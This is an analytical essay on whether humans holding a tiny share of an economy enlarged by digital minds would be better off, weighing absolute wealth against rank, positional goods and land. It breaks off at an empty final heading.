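# Absolute abundance and relative standing for humans with a tiny share of a vast economy

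## The argument that a tiny share is enough

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and whose interests may matter morally. If engineers learn to build such minds cheaply, the minds could multiply as fast as factories can make hardware, and the economy could grow to many thousands of times its present size. Humans might then own a tiny share of it and still be far richer than they are now. Whether that would be good for them depends on how much people gain from wealth itself and how much they gain from having as much as those around them.

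In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that leaving humans a tiny share of a vast economy could be a very good outcome for both humans and digital minds. They began from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much more from any sacrifice than others lose that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom replace the insulting name with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being.

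They list nine ways in which digital minds might reach that efficiency. A digital mind needs no housing and suffers no disease. On fast hardware it could experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and its designers could reduce the boredom and satiety that limit human pleasures. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month would run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Their list also includes ease of copying, which *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique from Arb Research, identifies as a mistake. Having more minds can increase total well-being, but it doesn't show that any one mind, or the whole population, gets more well-being from each unit of resources. The mistake does little harm to the larger argument, since low running costs would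 be enough to support it.

### Three policies

A total utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them. Once super-beneficiaries exist, Shulman and Bostrom observe, a simple view of this kind implies that humans should hand over everything and perish as soon as they are no longer useful. People who reject utilitarianism do not escape so easily either. If a state pays every resident the same basic income and digital minds count as residents, their numbers could push the payment below what a human needs to live. Against this background Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

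(A) Humans get all the resources there are.

(B) Super-beneficiaries get all of them.

(C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99%, and humans keep the remaining 0.01%.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is about 99.99% as good as B for a total utilitarian, and that from an ordinary human perspective it "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A. The utilitarian figure follows from assuming that well-being rises in proportion to resources, so giving up one part in ten thousand of the resources loses one part in ten thousand of the well-being. The human figure is a hedged guess. The Arb Research critique notes that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach it, and supplies the most likely reasoning, diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further unit of wealth adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. Whether 90% is right depends on how quickly those gains shrink.

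Shulman and Bostrom recommend C *ex ante*, before anyone knows which side will get its way. Suppose that without a deal B comes about with probability *p* and A otherwise, and that each side values its favourite outcome at 1 and the other side's favourite at roughly 0. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, the utilitarian prefers a guaranteed C as long as *p* is below 99.99%, and humans prefer it as long as the probability of A is below 90%. Both sides therefore prefer C for any *p* between 10% and 99.99%.

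In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested converting nearly all the accessible universe into matter optimised for pleasure while keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals, which he called a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to the words "in fractional terms". He argued that choosing to keep the reserve affects only the Milky Way, where, on his illustrative numbers, 10^24 beings would thrive instead of 10^45 even happier ones. The other galaxies don't make up for that loss, just as seven billion survivors don't excuse a murder. (Haggstrom admits that he would be inclined to keep the reserve too.) The same sum shows that his objection is strong against a utilitarian who can simply choose B, because then *p* is 1 and there is nothing to bargain over, but much weaker against one who might otherwise end up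 with A.

So C is a compromise between moral views, and it is not the best outcome on the standard ones. Hong (2024) shows this in *Group prioritarianism* by starting with a hundred happy humans and repeatedly replacing one of them with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times her well-being. Every replacement raises total well-being, average well-being, and a sum that gives extra weight to the worse-off. The final population, which contains no humans, therefore ranks highest on all three measures.

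Hong's solution is to give the extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. If humans turn a share *x* of resources into *x* units of well-being, super-beneficiaries turn their share *y* into *ky* units, and the goodness of the whole is √*x* + √(*ky*), then the two marginal gains are equal when *y* = *kx*. When super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the best split leaves humans with almost exactly 0.01%, which is policy C. Hong notes that this matches Shulman and Bostrom's guess, but the match supports the guess less than it seems to. Replacing the square root with a logarithm moves the best split to about half and half. Human well-being in this model is also proportional to resources, so humans under C would have one ten-thousandth of what A offers them, far less than nine tenths.

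### What the argument needs

A share is a fraction of a whole, while a level is the absolute amount someone can consume. If a baker's daughter inherits a tenth of the bakery and it grows into a chain, her share stays a tenth while her level rises. Here *s* is the fraction of all resources that humans hold together, and the growth factor *G* is the size of the whole economy as a multiple of today's. With a constant human population, the human level is *s* × *G* times what it is now. Under C, where *s* is 0.0001, humans match their present level when *G* reaches 10,000 and exceed it if the economy grows further.

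Shulman and Bostrom do not lay their case out as a list, but it needs four premises:

1. The economy becomes vast. *G* is far above 10,000, and the growth reaches the things that humans want.
2. Humans keep a fixed share of the whole, as opposed to a fixed sum that everyone else outgrows.
3. What matters to humans is their level, and above some high level further increases add little.
4. The share is secure, so that nobody takes it by force, by vote or by rewriting the law.

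If all four hold, humans under C live far better than today and nearly as well as they would under A.

Four objections apply to these premises. One challenges premise 1 on the grounds that growth cannot multiply some goods. Land on Earth, for example, is fixed in supply, so an economy a million times larger would have no more of it.

The objection that people care about rank challenges premise 3. It rests partly on positional goods, whose value depends on how much of them others have. A place near the front of a queue is one, since nobody can move up without moving someone else down. The objection also rests on relative standing, meaning a person's or group's rank, status and power compared with others. If a clerk's pay doubles while everyone else's in the office triples, her standing falls even though she earns more. How much this troubles her depends on her reference group, the people she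 compares herself with. Whether humans would compare themselves with digital minds is an open question.

Another objection to premise 3 applies even if people don't mind being the weaker party. Some philosophers hold that being the weaker party is bad in itself, especially when it amounts to domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. A tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim is dominated in this sense, even if the landlord is kind.

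The objection that a small holding may not be safe concerns premise 4 and also premise 2. Shulman and Bostrom recognize the objection themselves. They consider it harder to keep one side from trampling the other after the deal than to describe a future in which both do well.

They say less about rank. They note that pleasure drawn from status or from power over others is "structurally scarce", but they treat this as a defect of human psychology that digital minds could be free of, and they do not return to it when they estimate how humans would fare under C. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which revives the Milky Way proposal as a trade between people with common-sense values and total utilitarians, is more cautious about premise 3. Returns do not diminish for someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. Someone else might want more galaxy-sized art installations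 than a rival has, and then no number is enough while the rival is ahead.

### Two meanings of "near-Pareto"

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The case for C comes close to claiming that C is one, hence the name "near-Pareto argument". Shulman and Bostrom do not use this label, and the word "Pareto" appears in neither their 2020 paper nor its successor, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), which repeats the three policies and the estimates.

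"Near-Pareto" can mean that almost everyone gains compared with today, or that each side gets almost all it could have had. The percentages attached to C are claims in the second sense. The case for a gain over today depends on a separate remark, that digital minds would make possible wealth many orders of magnitude above current totals.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. If *G* is ten million, the human level under C is a thousand times today's. For someone to whom twice the resources are always twice as good, C is then a thousand times as good as the present but only a ten-thousandth as good as A. The reverse can hold for a surgeon who lives for her standing in her profession. If machines take over surgery under both A and C, she is almost as well off under C as under A, but she may well be worse off than today.

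### Who counts, and compared with what

Most of the digital minds that would benefit from C do not exist yet, and moral views differ on whether their future happiness is a reason to create them. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, usually someone who already exists or will exist anyway. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan for this view, "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On a strict version, humans have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and have a duty not to if their arrival would harm people alive now. Shulman and Bostrom also cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar for the argument that humans have reason never to create such beings because, once they existed, they would have the stronger claim to scarce resources.

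Strict views have a well-known problem, which Hong illustrates with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. If the present generation exploits the environment, its well-being is 110 and that of later people is 50. If it conserves, both have 100, but the later people are different, because the choice changes who is born. Most of us think exploiting is worse. But it is worse for nobody, since the people at 50 would otherwise never have lived, so on a strict view it is not worse. Shulman and Bostrom reject strict views on similar grounds, pointing to climate change. They find weaker versions more appealing, where existing people get extra weight but are not all that matters. Arb Research fairly objects that the climate case refutes only the claim that every improvement must be an improvement for somebody. One can reject that claim and still think that creating happy people is neutral.

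Even on a strict view, the verdict on C depends on the baseline, which in the table is the standpoint of humans before any digital minds exist.

| C compared with | Humans as a group have more resources if | Verdict on a strict person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| Today | *G* is above 10,000 | Better, provided that no existing person loses |
| A future without digital minds | *G* is above 10,000 times the growth that humans would have managed without them | Better or worse, depending on that growth |
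| Policy A, in which humans own everything | Never | Worse, even if the loss in well-being is slight |

If humans without digital minds would have made the economy ten times larger, then *G* has to pass 100,000 before C leaves them better off. No growth factor makes C better for humans than policy A, because A gives them ten thousand times as much out of the same economy. On a strict view, nothing then offsets the human loss, whether it is 10% or 1%. On a weaker view, the lives of the new minds can also count, and they may outweigh that loss.

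Once the digital minds have arrived, the baseline shifts again. They are now existing beings who could have had B, and, as Shulman and Bostrom note, the person-affecting complications drop away. *Repugnance and replacement*, which discusses how person-affecting views compare two populations at a time, describes a similar trap. Adding people with good lives while the existing people gain is an improvement, and so is rearranging the enlarged population so that the total, the average and the minimum all rise. Yet compared directly with the start, the end point can be worse for those who were there first. A move from today to C and then from C to B would follow a similar path. The parallel is imperfect, because B leaves humans with nothing and so lowers the minimum, but a utilitarian who looks only at the sum would take both steps. The digital minds could therefore come to see the humans' 0.01%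 as a waste, even though everyone had reason to accept the bargain beforehand.

The share *s* also doesn't show that almost everyone gains, because it is a total for humanity. Let *G* be one million, so that humans together have a hundred times what they have now. If one person in a thousand owns all of it, the average has risen a hundredfold, but 999 people in every thousand have nothing. To address this, Bostrom and Shulman's later paper proposes three minimum levels, and they think the case gets weaker as the demands rise. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a "fantastically good life". The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources of the accessible universe. The third is that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction of the total, for example 10%, with a broad distribution. For eight billion people, the quadrillionths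 add up to 0.0008% of everything, about a twelfth of what C sets aside for humans, so C has ample room to guarantee each person that amount. The 10% figure is a thousand times more than C allows.

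## How much a tiny share buys

If humans hold a share *s* of an economy that has grown *G*-fold, they have *s* × *G* times what they have today, so they break even when *G* = 1/*s*. Under policy C, their share is one ten-thousandth, so breaking even takes 10,000-fold growth. They would have 1% of what they have now if the economy had grown only 100-fold, and 100 times as much if it had grown a millionfold.

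The world's assets are worth roughly $500 trillion today. A ten-thousandth of that is $50 billion, or about $6 for each of eight billion people. After 10,000-fold growth, the same share would come to about $62,000 per person, which is what the average person owns now. After millionfold growth, it would be more than $6 million. If the human population doubles, it would take 20,000-fold growth for that share to match what the average person owns now.

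In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander worked out what share people would need for a given amount of growth. He had written a satirical post, Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared joining a "permanent underclass" once AI made their work worthless. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander joked that the worst case was owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* makes the argument more seriously. If the economy grows 100-fold, people without savings stay as well off as today if they get 1% of wealth, and if it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% is enough. These are the break-even shares, 1/*G*. C offers a hundredth of the break-even share in the first case and a hundred times that share in the second.

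Alexander expects people to reach his targets because charity in the United States already redistributes about 2% of income and government about 25%. That is good evidence for a share of 1%, but the government figure alone is 2,500 times larger than a share of 0.01%. He also offers the reassurance that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million after 100-fold growth, which applies to people who own that much stock and can afford not to sell it early. He concedes that workers in the first industries affected may have "a very bad time" before the growth arrives, and that there may be very many of them.

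Timing also matters for C. If the human share has already dropped to 0.01% when the economy is only a thousand times larger, humans have a tenth of what they have today. To keep them from falling below today's level, their share must never drop below 1/*G*. At 3.5% a year, about the usual pace of world growth, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 270 years. At 30% a year, compounded continuously, it takes about 31 years.

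In some of the most optimistic published scenarios, the economy grows by far less than 10,000-fold. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, released *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. In its scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and so does the average person's real wealth. (The footnote with this figure reads "200x orders of magnitude", evidently a slip.) According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, every citizen in the scenario receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These gains depend on humans keeping nearly the whole economy. With C's share, they would have 2% of what they have now.

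### How far growth could go

Shulman has estimated the room for growth from the energy available. Humanity uses on the order of 10^13 watts, a few thousand per person at most, while about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% or 10% of that sunlight would give about a million watts per person. This is close to the most that the Earth could sustain, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A human brain runs on 20 watts and a human body on 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, each person's million watts could power 50,000 brains' worth of AI labour, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Shulman prices each brain's worth of labour at $100 an hour, around the clock, which is almost a million dollars a year, or about $50 billion a year per person for all 50,000.

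But that is the whole economy divided by the number of humans, which is policy A. Under policy C, each person gets a ten-thousandth of that amount, or 100 watts. That is less than a tenth of the power the average person uses now, but it would run five AI workers, together worth over $4 million a year at Shulman's prices.

The same 100 watts looks like poverty or great wealth depending on the measure. Measured in energy, the economy has grown roughly a thousandfold, and C falls short of the break-even point. Measured in labour at today's wages, the economy has grown by a factor in the millions, and C is far beyond the break-even point. The labour measure is surely too generous, because it values 400 trillion workers at a wage that skilled people earn only while they are scarce. The energy measure is too harsh, because five tireless expert assistants are worth more than the electricity they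 use. On Earth alone, it is therefore unclear whether C would leave humans richer than today.

The answer is clearer beyond Earth. Shulman puts the solar energy available in the rest of the solar system at about 2 billion times what reaches the Earth, and Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* puts it at about a billion times. If industry captured the same fraction of that energy, C would give each person 200 billion watts, or 2% of what all of humanity uses today. This would not add land on Earth, but a ten-thousandth of an economy on the scale of the solar system would be a fortune in goods that people can make from energy and matter.

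### Testing the 90% estimate

In the case for C, it is easier to show that humans would be richer than today than to support Shulman and Bostrom's guess that C offers 90% or more of what A does. One way to test that guess is to measure gains from today's level and calculate the share of A's gain that C would deliver. Let *c* be the human level, with today's level as 1. Then *c* is *G* under A and *G*/10,000 under C.

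Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount. Going from today to A is then worth log₁₀ *G* steps. C always falls four steps short, because 10,000 is 10^4. C's part of A's gain is

(log₁₀ *G* − 4) / log₁₀ *G* = 1 − 4/log₁₀ *G*.

At *G* = 10^6 this is one third. To reach 90%, the four missing steps must make up a tenth of the total, which requires forty steps, or *G* = 10^40.

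The result is very different if human wants level off. Suppose well-being is 1 − 1/*c*. It is 0 at today's level, 0.9 at ten times that level and 0.99 at a hundred times, and it approaches 1 but never reaches it. C then delivers 90% of A's gain when *G* is about 10^5.

| Growth factor *G* | Human level under C (today = 1) | C's part of A's gain, logarithmic | C's part of A's gain, levelling off |
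|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10^5 | 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 10^6 | 100 | 33% | 99% |
| 10^10 | 10^6 | 60% | over 99.99% |
| 10^40 | 10^36 | 90% | almost 100% |

Choosing a different zero point makes little difference in the logarithmic case. Measuring gains from a tenth of today's level, which is nearer to bare subsistence, lowers the required growth from 10^40 to 10^39.

On Shulman's figures, the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^13 times as much energy as humanity uses, and an economy that grew in proportion would bring C to 71% of A's gain. The Milky Way has some hundred billion stars, and the reachable universe holds roughly 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. On the generous assumption that every star in that volume shines like the Sun, their combined output would be about 10^35 times humanity's energy use, and an economy that grew to match would bring C to 89%.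 Growth by a factor of 10^40 would take all that energy and a further hundred-thousandfold increase in the value that people get from each unit of it. With logarithmic well-being, the 90% estimate is therefore far too high for any economy until civilisation has used up everything within reach, when it becomes nearly right.

A larger share would help much sooner. To get 90% of A's gain under the logarithm, humans need a share equal to *G* to the power of −1/10. That is 25% of everything at *G* = 10^6, and about 4% at the scale of the Sun's output. The 10% share that Bostrom and Shulman give as the most demanding minimum in their later paper would be enough once *G* reaches ten billion. The case for policy C's tiny share therefore depends on assuming that human wants level off early. If they do, C passes the test soon after the break-even point.

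### Judging a windfall from where one stands

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler on AI Prospects, makes another argument for sharing, based on a thousandfold expansion. Two actors each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only at the other's expense, and either would gain a good deal by seizing 90%. If the stock is about to grow a thousandfold, an equal split leaves each with 1,000 times what they started with, while seizing 90% would give the winner 1,800 times. On a logarithmic scale, the seizure adds only about 9% to the winner's gain, and a fight over it could destroy everything. Drexler calls futures "Paretotopian" when almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off.

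Drexler acknowledges a difficulty with the logarithm here. It gives every doubling the same value, so going from $100 million to $200 million a year counts for as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. Likewise, going from 50% to 90% is worth exactly as much after the expansion as before it, and looks small only beside the much larger gain that both sides make anyway. Drexler replies that most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling an enormous windfall. He concludes that people judge the outcomes from where they stand when they decide. His argument depends on this, so it applies only if they face one huge step and decide on it in advance. If they faced a series of small steps and judged each from the last, greed would return.

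This is a plausible description of how people choose, and it supports C in one respect. Someone on an ordinary income may well find a hundred times as much nearly as attractive as a million times as much. But Drexler's argument suits generous splits much better than tiny shares. He compares a half with nine tenths, whereas an actor left with 0.01% after a thousandfold expansion would have less than at the start.

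He also mentions non-rivalrous goods, such as information, which one person can use without leaving less for others. These goods are a reason to think *s* × *G* understates the human level. If digital minds pay for research that leads to a cure for a human disease, or write software for their own purposes, humans could use the results without giving up any of their share.

### Whether length of life levels off

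It is easier to believe that people's wants level off for houses and meals than for years of life. This became the central point in a dispute over the epilogue to *AI 2040*, which describes how people divide up space after superintelligent AI arrives. Astral Codex Ten explains that the forecasters kept this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies. In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim on space and may sell it. Some people buy up others' claims, and the pre-AI distribution of wealth becomes a permanent distribution of galaxies. Those at the bottom are still rich by 2026 standards, and the epilogue presents the inequality as tolerable in an otherwise wonderful future.

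One critic answered that a larger share gives its owner a longer life. Thinking and staying alive use up negentropy, roughly the ordered energy that can still do work, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. A person with one galaxy will die about a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand, however comfortable both are until then. The critic would rather make the claims impossible to sell. In the discussion under *AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader doubted that many people would sell, because each claim would cover something like a ten-billionth of the reachable universe and there might not be enough money on Earth to tempt more than a small minority of holders.

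The lifespan argument applies even more strongly to policy C. If humans used their whole share to stay alive, they would live 10,000 times longer under A than under C. Someone who values life in proportion to its length would find C about 0.01% as good as A. No amount of growth would change that ratio, because growth would lengthen both lives by the same factor. This is the linear case that the 90% estimate has to exclude, and it comes from the desire to stay alive, which nearly everybody has.

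How much weight this objection deserves depends on how people value the distant future. If someone gives each year 4% less weight than the year before, the first 200 years of her life provide 99.97% of the value of living forever, so she would hardly distinguish a billion years from ten trillion. Many philosophers regard such discounting as a bias. The critics add that although 100 billion years and 10 trillion both sound like "forever" today, the difference would be plain to a person in the last of the 100 billion years, watching others carry on. Drexler instead judges the outcome from the beginning, when the people who have to agree to a bargain will actually be deciding. His viewpoint is therefore better for predicting whether humans would accept C, but the objection still applies to whether they would be right to accept it.

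### A falling share and a rising level

So far this section has assumed that the share is fixed. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives an argument for why it might be. Once AI does all the work, including that of entrepreneurs, nobody can get ahead by working. Everyone gets about equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so all fortunes grow at the same pace and the distribution of wealth barely changes, however fast the economy expands.

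Equal returns are not quite enough for this, since the owners must also spend at equal rates. Suppose the economy grows 30% a year and human assets earn 30% as well, but humans consume 5% of their assets each year while the other owners reinvest everything. Human assets then grow at 25%. With continuous compounding, the results after 20 years are:

- the economy is e^6, or about 403 times, as large
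- human assets, and human consumption with them, are e^5, or about 148 times, as large
- the human share is e^−1, or about 37%, of what it was.

The share halves every 14 years even though nobody has taken anything. If humans also invest less well than the other owners and earn 25%, their share falls to 14% of its starting value in the same 20 years, while the absolute level still rises 55-fold.

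A shrinking share does not lower humans' absolute level as long as growth continues, but growth at 30% a year cannot continue for long. If output stays in proportion to energy, the economy would need all of the Sun's energy after about a century. Humans who began with everything and consumed 5% of their assets a year would by then own about half a percent of the economy, which is still fifty times what C allows. If returns then fell to 3% and humans kept consuming 5%, they would lose 2% of their assets every year, and their level would halve every 35 years. To keep it steady, they would have to consume no more than the 3% they earn.

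In the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel take this logic to its conclusion. Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. If robots can do all the work, this no longer happens, because more robots can always put more equipment to use. Nearly everything would then end up with those who were richest when the transition happened, and among them with those who save the most and invest for long-run growth. A family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back, because there would be no wages to start again from.

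They advise saving almost everything, but they address this advice to readers who care about "your place in the future distribution, rather than your absolute future budget". After 20 years, the humans who consume 5% a year have lost most of their share but are 148 times richer. Anyone who cares only about their absolute budget has no reason to compete with the most patient savers.

Multiplying wealth by 148 does nothing for people who start with none. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% own no stock. The main remedy that Trammell and Patel propose is a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that the capital doesn't move abroad. They also discuss a minimum rate of spending, to stop the wealth of the most patient from outgrowing everyone else's, and a maximum rate, to stop the poorest from running down assets that they and their heirs will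 need forever. The maximum is more useful for keeping up the human level under C, especially once growth slows.

Trammell and Patel are writing about rich and poor humans. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, points out that their conclusion depends on several unstated assumptions, including that humans continue to own most of the capital. If digital minds can own assets, they are likely to be the most patient savers, because they cost little to run. The human share would then fall towards zero even without theft or bad luck. In that case C's 0.01% is better understood as temporary, unless some rule keeps the share fixed.

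Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider the extreme case, in which humans own no capital and live on a tax. An AI system owns everything. Each year its capital yields *A* times its own size, counting what remains of the capital itself. The system spends a fixed fraction of this on its own goals and keeps a fraction γ. The government takes a fraction τ of what is left for humans to consume, and the remainder is next year's capital, so that

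*K* next year = (1 − τ) × γ × *A* × *K* this year.

Korinek and Lockwood compare this tax to harvesting a growing tree. A heavier harvest feeds people better now but leaves a smaller tree. If human well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being relative to this year's. The usual value of 0.96 gives a rate of 4%, regardless of how productive the AI is. A more productive AI makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes future people richer, so they need today's savings less. With logarithmic well-being, these two effects cancel exactly.

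They do not cancel if extra consumption loses its value faster than the logarithm implies. Korinek and Lockwood work out an example in which people are only half as willing to shift consumption between years as they would be under the logarithm. When γ*A* is 1.2, so that untaxed capital would grow by 20% a year, the best tax rate rises to about 11%. Humans then consume 2.6 times as much in the first year as they would under the 4% tax, but the capital grows by only 7% a year instead of 15%. After 14 years, people under the 4% tax consume more, and after 50 years they consume 13 times as much. The higher tax is still better for people whose wants level off, because it gives them more while they are relatively poor.

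The function in this example is the same as 1 − 1/*c*, apart from a constant that doesn't affect anyone's choices. With this function, C reaches 90% of A's gain at a growth factor of only 10^5. Korinek and Lockwood describe functions like this one, which flatten faster than the logarithm, as the most relevant empirically. That gives Shulman and Bostrom's guess better support than they provided themselves. But the support is limited, because such estimates come from people on present-day incomes and are a thin basis for claims about people a hundred or a million times richer.

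This model gives no weight to the AI's interests, so 4% is what humans would take if they considered only themselves. They leave the rest to grow so that they can take more later. A tax of 0.01% a year, as small as the share in C, would at first give them a four-hundredth of the consumption that the 4% tax provides. The smaller tax would eventually provide more because the capital would grow faster, but only after 147 years. Most people alive when it began would live to see that only if medicine had greatly lengthened their lives.

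## Goods that growth cannot multiply

The human level, *s* × *G*, measures how much humans can buy of the things industry can make more of. But a particular stretch of coast has room for only so many houses. If everyone becomes a thousand times richer and still wants to live there, the houses will cost a thousand times as much and the same number of families will live in them.

The economist Fred Hirsch built a theory on this observation in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted the material economy, whose output can keep rising, with a "positional economy" of things that are scarce in some absolute or social sense, or that get worse as more people use them, as roads do. In the part of the book titled "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity", he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy people's wish for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. As these wishes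 become more important, extra output does less to give people what they want.

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited but finds Hirsch needlessly gloomy about it. Lee sums up Hirsch's book by saying that Americans may all have a car in the garage, but they can't all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard. These are scarce for different reasons. Nobody can make more land in the Hamptons. Harvard could admit a million students, but its degree would then no longer set anyone apart. The reason for the scarcity matters here because it affects whether digital minds would make things worse for humans.

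### Land, rank and lawyers

Land is the clearest example of a good in fixed supply. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, adds minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, restricted road lanes and cleared flight paths for private jets. Digital minds would compete for whatever their hardware needs, including minerals and space for the machines. They would compete for beaches and historical artefacts only if they shared the human taste for them, and running on a computer does not imply that they would.

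Goods valued for rank, which Cass (2023) calls "position-defined" in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, are scarce by definition. Whether digital minds take these goods from humans depends on whether they are allowed to compete for them. Chess engines beat every human player, but Trammell points out that people still spend more on watching humans play, and human champions don't lose their titles to machines. Society as a whole has no separate competition for humans, so if prestige comes from running the largest company or holding the highest office, a digital mind in that position leaves one fewer for humans.

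Competition for rank also affects people who never chose to compete. When one family builds a bigger house, the neighbours' houses start to look small, an effect the economist Robert Frank calls a positional externality. In what he calls an expenditure cascade, the rich spend more, the group just below compares itself with them and spends more to keep up, and the same happens in each group below, including people who can't afford it. Frank would discourage this spending with a progressive tax on consumption. Digital minds that live in data centres and own nothing resembling a house may not be part of these comparisons, but those with bodies, homes and human friends could well rank at the top. Experiments can test how much income people would give up to gain rank.

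Some goods are useful in themselves but less useful when a rival has more of them. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift wrote about these goods in 2006, with education as their main example. A bachelor's degree helps more in the job market when few other applicants have one. Brighouse and Swift note that education brings higher pay only under certain conditions, and that equal wages or a lottery for jobs would end the link between education and pay. Full automation would also end it, because machines would do every job. People would then study because the subject interests them, and a digital mind's learning would not make theirs less valuable.

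Lawyers and skilled negotiators are harder to dismiss, because the opposing party may be a digital mind. Trammell calls such things "contest goods" and includes weapons, cybersecurity and marketing. If success depends on a side's share of total spending, growth doesn't help, because *G* multiplies both that side's spending and the total. A side with a ten-thousandth of the money would win about once in ten thousand attempts, however rich it was.

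Some contests work differently. Trammell suggests that once both sides of a lawsuit have spent enough, the result may turn on the evidence, and further spending is nearly useless. Humans would then need good lawyers, which a high absolute level of wealth can buy, and it would hardly matter that their opponents could afford more. In a war, heavy spending may instead outweigh the luck that sometimes lets the weaker side win, so that the bigger spender almost always wins and a high absolute level of wealth does little to protect the other side. Whether humans could keep their share at all also depends partly on which pattern holds in law and politics.

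Many people want to help the badly off but don't object to inequality as such. Brighouse and Swift argue that these goods can give such people a reason to limit inequality. If a poor person's schooling loses value whenever a rich person's improves, helping the poor may require holding back the rich, even when nobody receives what the rich give up. Freiman's *Priority and Position* (2014) describes the argument as reaching egalitarian conclusions without egalitarian premises. A defender of policy C who cares only about the human level could therefore have reason to limit how far digital minds pull ahead.

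Freiman replies, as Cass reports, that inequality can also increase the supply of what people compete for. A highly educated elite may found new industries and create better jobs for everyone else. This is plausible for jobs but less convincing for contests between humans and digital minds, because much of the growth under C would consist of more digital minds with more hardware.

Cass also discusses wealth as a means of taking part in society. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, whereas a labourer in his own day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Today the equivalents are a smartphone, a credit card and an address. If business and public life came to require thinking at a thousand times human speed, a person a hundred times richer than she is today could still be shut out. Separate human institutions, like the chess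 league, would avoid some of this exclusion, but only for activities that people can carry on among themselves.

### How much land a tiny share buys

The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, including deserts and ice. Divided equally among eight billion people, that is about 18,600 square metres each, or nearly two hectares.

Suppose that all of it is for sale in a single market at one price per square metre, and that everyone spends a fixed fraction of income on it. Humans have a share *s* of all income and spend a fraction *h* of it on land, while digital minds spend a fraction *d* of theirs. The part of the land that humans get is

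*sh* / (*sh* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

Under C, *s* is 0.0001. If humans and digital minds spend the same fraction on land, humans get 0.01% of it, or 1.9 square metres each, about the size of a single bed. The table shows what happens when humans spend 10% and digital minds spend less.

| Digital minds spend on land | Humans' part of the land | Land per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.9 m² |
| 5% | 0.02% | 3.7 m² |
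| 0.1% | 1% | 184 m² |
| 0.001% | 50% | 9,300 m² |
| 0.00001% | 99% | 18,400 m² |

The growth factor *G* does not appear in the formula. Under these assumptions, humans get the same amount of land whether the economy grows tenfold or a millionfold, because the price of land rises with everyone's income.

The results depend on the assumptions. Land varies, and humans may want the coasts and river valleys while digital minds put their machines in deserts. That would leave people with better land than the table implies. People might also spend more than 10% on land if it becomes expensive. But even if they spend everything they have and digital minds spend 0.1%, humans get only 9% of the land.

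People's share of a particular good can therefore differ from their share of wealth. In the third row, people with 0.01% of the wealth get 1% of the land, a hundred times their share of wealth, because they care about land a hundred times as much, relative to income, as digital minds do. By the same reasoning, they would get almost all of the things that digital minds scarcely want, and less than 0.01% of anything that digital minds want more than humans do.

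The third row also shows a tension within policy C. Both sides together spend about 0.1% of all income on land, so landowners receive about 0.1% of all income as rent, which is ten times the 0.01% that C leaves to humans. Humans own all the land today, so they could fall to C's share only by selling or losing most of it. If land does become precious to digital minds, a fixed percentage of total wealth is a poor description of what humans should ask for.

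### Reserves, substitutes and modest tastes

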